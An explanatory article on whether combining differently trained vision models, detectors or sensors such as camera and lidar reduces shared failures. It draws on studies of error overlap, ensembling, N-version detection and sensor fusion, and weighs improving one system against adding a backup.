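Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how much each kind of difference in training changes a model's errors. They collected 82 models that sort photographs into ImageNet's categories and used ResNet-50, a common network trained on ImageNet's labels, as the baseline. The main analysis covered 50 models with accuracies between 74 and 78 percent, so that differences in errors wouldn't simply reflect one model being much more accurate.

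For each pair, they calculated the error inconsistency, I, which is the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right. With error rates e₁ and e₂,

joint failure rate = (e₁ + e₂ − I) ÷ 2

because adding the error rates counts every shared failure twice. The table gives some of their results, with joint failure rates calculated from this formula.

| Second model | Difference from ResNet-50 | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Combined accuracy |
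|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | New random start | 8.5% | 19.4% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.1% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, larger collection | 12.5% | 16.6% | 79.7% |
| CLIP (small) | Objective and collection | 16.9% | 15.5% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN | Objective and collection | 23.0% | 12.5% | 83.4% |

Changing training settings such as the learning rate gave an error inconsistency of 8.5 to 11.3 percent, and changing the architecture gave 10.3 to 14.7 percent. The largest difference came from ALIGN, a Google model that learned from captioned web pictures. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5 percent of images and ALIGN on 75.5 percent, and combining them raised accuracy to 83.4 percent. Even so, both were wrong on the same images more than twice as often as the 5.8 percent expected if their errors were independent.

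The paper also gives direct counts of the images that both models got wrong. These are about 5 percentage points lower than the table's figures, but the drop from the new random start to the CLIP model is the same, about 4 points.

The models in the most different pairs had both different training pictures and different training objectives, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pictures. Among the models of similar accuracy, none differed from ResNet-50 only in having separately collected pictures. ViT-S/16 learned from labels, as ResNet-50 did, but used the larger collection behind ImageNet. Its error inconsistency was still lower than that of ViT-B/16, which had trained on ImageNet alone. A bigger collection that overlaps with the old one is evidently not enough to make a model fail on very different images.

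There is some indirect evidence that the training pictures matter. The small CLIP model did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural things. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's training pictures came from a separate and very different collection. A buyer might hope for a similar difference with rain capes if one supplier had many training pictures from wet cities and the other didn't.

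### Averages, votes and alarms

At least one of ResNet-50 and ALIGN was right on 87.5 percent of images. Combining their predictions gave an accuracy 4 points lower because the combined prediction sometimes matched the wrong model's answer.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined models by averaging their logits, after rescaling each model's logits so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. An average favors the more confident model. For a simplified example using probabilities, suppose two systems classify an image of a person in a rain cape. The first assigns 90 percent to "tent" and 10 percent to "person", and the second assigns 20 percent to "tent" and 80 percent to "person". The average still favors "tent", at 55 percent. The second system would have to assign more than 90 percent to "person" to change the result.

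Averaging therefore works best when a system is less confident about its mistakes. Differently trained models in the study often behaved this way, since the one that was right tended to be more confident. But it's uncertain whether confidence remains a good guide on unfamiliar images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a 2025 review, describes earlier research on this as contradictory. It cites one study in which combining diverse models improved calibration and another in which combined networks were not necessarily better calibrated than single ones.

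A majority vote ignores confidence and needs at least three systems. An operator can also compare the systems' answers and raise an alarm if they differ, which leaves the decision to a person or a safe fallback. The table shows what usually happens with three systems.

| Method | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Right, unless the wrong system is very confident | Wrong, unless the other system is very confident | Nearly always wrong |
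| Majority vote | Right | Wrong if the two agree, otherwise no majority | Wrong if at least two agree, otherwise no majority |
| Alarm on disagreement | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm only if the answers differ |

An average can occasionally be right when every system is wrong, if the right answer was a close second choice for all of them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted 5,192 images that both ResNet-50 and the small CLIP model got wrong, and the average was right on 355 of them. With two versions of ResNet-50, the average was right on only 94 of 7,154. None of the three methods helps when all the systems give the same wrong label with high confidence, such as "tent" for a cape.

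### When adding systems makes the answer worse

Bugaud's comparison of 17 vision-language models shows how much accuracy depends on which model's answer is chosen. On GQA, a test of questions about the objects in a picture and how they relate, a weighted vote was right 64.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than the best single model. Always picking the best answer any model gave would have reached 83.4 percent. On a test about reading text in pictures, the vote was right 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for the best single model.

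Giving each family of models a single vote prevents a large family from outvoting the rest. On the main benchmark, this recovered 26 percent of the questions on which the best model had been outvoted. But it also gave weak families more influence, which lowered accuracy on easier questions, so overall accuracy fell from 86.7 to 86.6 percent. Bugaud got better results by training a separate program to choose among the models' answers, which raised accuracy on GQA to 66.5 percent. However, such a program learns from questions with known answers, which are not available for sights that nobody anticipated.

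Combining object detectors can add false objects as well as recover missed ones. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested five detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They compared accepting an object when any detector reports it, when at least half do, and when all do.

Every real object and every false detection counted as an item that a detector could get right or wrong. On average, a single detector was wrong on 19.4 percent of the items in an image, while all five were wrong together on only 4.4 percent. But the share that every detector got right fell from 80.6 percent with one detector to 62.8 percent with five, so the rule for combining them mattered more with each detector added.

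The results were less impressive when the researchers scored the final output by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding real objects and penalizes false ones. The best single detector scored 58.8 percent, and four detectors together scored 60.9 percent when at least half had to agree. Adding the weakest detector lowered this to 55.9 percent, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 41.0 percent.

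Two detectors with quite different designs, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7.1 percent of items, about half the rate for two versions of YOLO. But accepting every object that either one reported gave a lower mAP than using FCOS alone, so a buyer can halve the joint failure rate and still get worse output. The experiment used familiar objects in a simulated town, and it varied the detectors' designs rather than their training data.

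Nagao and Machida also gave one detector images from up to five cameras mounted side by side. The share of items it got wrong in every view fell from 19.4 to 9.7 percent. But when any view could add an object, the combined mAP also fell, from 52.2 to 38.7 percent. Part of that loss comes from the test, which counted only objects visible to the center camera.

### Does the advantage survive an unfamiliar sight?

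ImageNet is a favorable test for a backup because every photograph belongs to a category on the models' list, and most of the models had trained on ImageNet or used it to fit their final stage. The joint failure rate of 12.5 percent for ResNet-50 and ALIGN is therefore weak evidence of how often they would both fail on a sight missing from both training collections.

The best reason for optimism is a study of skin diseases, cited by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, in which an ensemble of models with different training objectives and data did better on out-of-distribution cases. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues themselves joined the features of pairs of models and tested the combinations on Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. The best pair, a CLIP model and Google's ViT-G/14, scored 91.4 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for the best single model. But CLIP and another Google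 model, MPL, scored only 88.0 percent, although the two pairs had almost the same error inconsistency. Models that make different errors therefore don't necessarily combine well on new pictures.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue for using one better model. They found that a larger network could match an ensemble's robustness to unfamiliar images, and that the ensemble's accuracy on those images depended strongly on its accuracy on familiar ones. However, the members of a deep ensemble typically share a design and training procedure and differ only in their random starting weights. Their findings are therefore a strong argument against using several near-copies, but a weaker one against adding a system trained on different pictures.

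In two studies, one by Kang and colleagues and one by Vo and colleagues, vision-language models often failed together on altered material. This is less encouraging, but neither study used a sight that is common in the world.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count how often systems trained on deliberately different collections fail together on common sights they were not trained for. Until one does, a buyer can only test two candidates on sights that one supplier has probably photographed and the other probably hasn't. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares models in a simple way, by collecting the cases that one model fails and checking how the others do on those cases alone.

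### Cameras, lidar and radar

A second sensor, such as lidar or radar, detects a different signal from a camera. Lidar sends out laser pulses, times their return and builds a cloud of points that shows where surfaces are. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. A solid object can return a laser pulse even if nobody has labeled a picture of it, so a car could avoid an object it can't recognize by treating any dense group of points in its path as an obstacle.

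However, the software that names objects in a lidar scan usually learns from examples too. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) therefore treats unfamiliar inputs as a possible cause of failure for both the lidar and camera detectors in Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and checked which of 187,544 labeled objects each detector found. The table shows the results, with an independence baseline calculated from each detector's miss rate.

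| Objects | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Baseline for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Within 10 meters | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 meters | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Beyond 50 meters | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 29.4% |

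Lidar found 42 percent of the objects that the camera missed, and the camera found 22 percent of those that lidar missed. Both sensors were therefore useful, but they missed the same objects about one and a half times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Distance explains only some of this overlap. Faraway objects cover few pixels and return few laser pulses, but joint failures were also more common than independence would predict within each range of distances. Objects hidden behind something else may explain part of the rest, since both sensors view the scene from the same car.

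These figures don't mean that driverless cars miss a third of all objects, because the test included very distant objects and counted an object as missed if a detector placed it too inaccurately. The balance between the sensors varied by object. The camera alone found nearly 17 percent of traffic cones but only 3 percent of trucks, which are large enough to return many pulses. This suggests that a camera remains useful as a backup for small objects, even at close range.

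All the objects belonged to familiar categories, and the researchers left out the effects of light and weather. Lidar might do relatively better on a solid object that looks strange, such as a person in an unusual costume. It might do worse on an object with an unfamiliar shape, or on a thin one that returns few points. No published test seems to have measured this with objects missing from both detectors' training data.

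Tests on race cars show other ways sensors complement each other. In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026), lidar and radar together gave the most accurate distances to other cars, and adding a camera let the system track them from farther away. Neither improvement involved recognizing new kinds of objects.

### What a second sensor leaves unchanged

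A car with two sensors may still have only one recognition system, because many designs feed both signals into a single network that learns during training how much to rely on each. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested what happens to such networks when lidar data goes missing. The mAP of BEVFusion and TransFusion dropped by 89 and 95 percent, respectively. The cameras were still working, but the networks had learned to depend on lidar and could barely detect objects from images alone. A separate camera-only detector would have been a much better backup.

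Faults can also arise between the sensors. Software that combines camera and lidar data has to know exactly how each sensor is positioned. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that if this calibration is wrong, the combined data misplaces objects even though each sensor appears to work properly.

Shared labels are a less obvious reason that two systems can fail together. Suppose a company trains both its camera and its lidar detector on boxes that annotators drew around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a set of recorded drives. If the annotators had no category for a rolling suitcase, neither detector learns to report one, even if both sensors recorded hundreds of them. A shared map can cause a similar problem if it shows a closed road as open.

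A second sensor also can't correct software that runs after recognition. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, but wrong predictions caused both the collisions with the towed pickup and the school bus fault, and a second view of the same vehicles would probably not have corrected those predictions. Lidar is also of limited help with a ramp-closure sign, because the sign's meaning is in its printed words rather than its shape.

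An operator can at least check where the sensors disagree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* describes six comparisons for a simulated car running Apollo, one for each pair of outputs from lidar, camera, radar and the software that combines them. Each comparison checks for objects that one output misses, puts in a different place or labels differently. If lidar and radar report an obstacle but the camera and combined outputs don't, the disagreements suggest that the camera detector and the combining software failed. If all four outputs miss the obstacle, the comparisons can't detect the error because there is no disagreement.

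### One better system or two different ones?

If a system has error rate e and its backup also fails on a share c of the first system's mistakes, the two fail together at a rate of e × c. Improving the first system lowers the failure rate more than adding the backup only if the improved system's error rate is below e × c. When one ResNet-50 backs up another, c is 83 percent, so removing just over a sixth of the first network's errors would be more effective than adding the second network. When ALIGN is the backup, c is 53 percent, and the improvement would have to remove almost half of the errors.

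MPL, which had learned from a much larger collection, was wrong on only 9.8 percent of ImageNet's images, a smaller share than ResNet-50 and ALIGN both got wrong. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues then combined MPL with ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was right on some of the images MPL got wrong, nearly 2 percent of the total, so both models failed on only about 8 percent. But averaging their answers lowered accuracy from MPL's 90.2 percent to 89.0 percent.

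Using ResNet-50 only to raise an alarm would avoid that loss but produce many false alarms. Exactly one of the two models was right on 17.4 percent of images, and about nine times out of ten it was MPL. An operator would have to check all of these images to catch the few mistakes that ResNet-50 could have corrected.

Adding weaker models can still improve accuracy. The same researchers started with a model that was right on 82.9 percent of images, added several others, none of them above 77.4 percent, and reached 86.7 percent. The most useful additions differed in training objective, training data or both. A weak model seems to help most when the stronger one still makes many mistakes and the two have learned from different material.

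Overall accuracy can lead to the wrong choice when a pattern is unanticipated. System A, from the rain cape example, fails on every cape (2 percent of images) and on 1 percent of the rest. System B fails on 3 percent of ordinary images, independently of A. The table compares ways to spend money on reducing failures. For pairs of systems, it counts only the images that both get wrong.

| Choice | Failures on capes | Failures on other images | Failures overall |
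|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 1% | 2.98% |
| A, improved on ordinary images | 100% | 0.5% | 2.49% |
| A, retrained with pictures of capes | 15% | 1% | 1.28% |
| A and B, if B also lacks capes | 100% | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| A and B, if B fails on 20% of capes | 20% | 0.03% | 0.43% |

Halving A's errors on ordinary images would greatly improve its test results but wouldn't help it with people in capes. If B has learned from pictures of capes, adding it gives the lowest joint failure rate, even though B alone is wrong on 3.34 percent of images and looks worse than A. If B wasn't trained on capes either, the pair still fails on all of them, and retraining A on capes would be better. But the company can do that only once it knows about the problem, whereas a B trained on capes could help before anyone notices it.

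The pair's joint failure rate is also a best case, because it assumes that someone identifies the right answer whenever only one system is right. If B fails on 20 percent of capes, this happens on about 5.5 percent of all images. At a million images a day, that is about 55,000 disagreements to resolve, and A is right in more than half of them. A hospital may be able to handle that, but a car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle will brake for B's false alarms as well as A's.

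Running two systems also requires more computing power and more testing. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that training or running several large models can be prohibitively expensive. The cheapest way to get a second system is to fine-tune it from the same pretrained model as the first, but the paper adds that such models tend to be too alike for combining them to help much.

If a buyer's first system is weak and has a known gap in its training, the buyer should usually improve it before adding a second. A second system becomes more attractive when the first is already good on known sights, the second supplier gathered its pictures in different places, and there is time to resolve disagreements. The buyer should then measure how often the second system is right when the first is wrong, using pictures from the place where both will operate.
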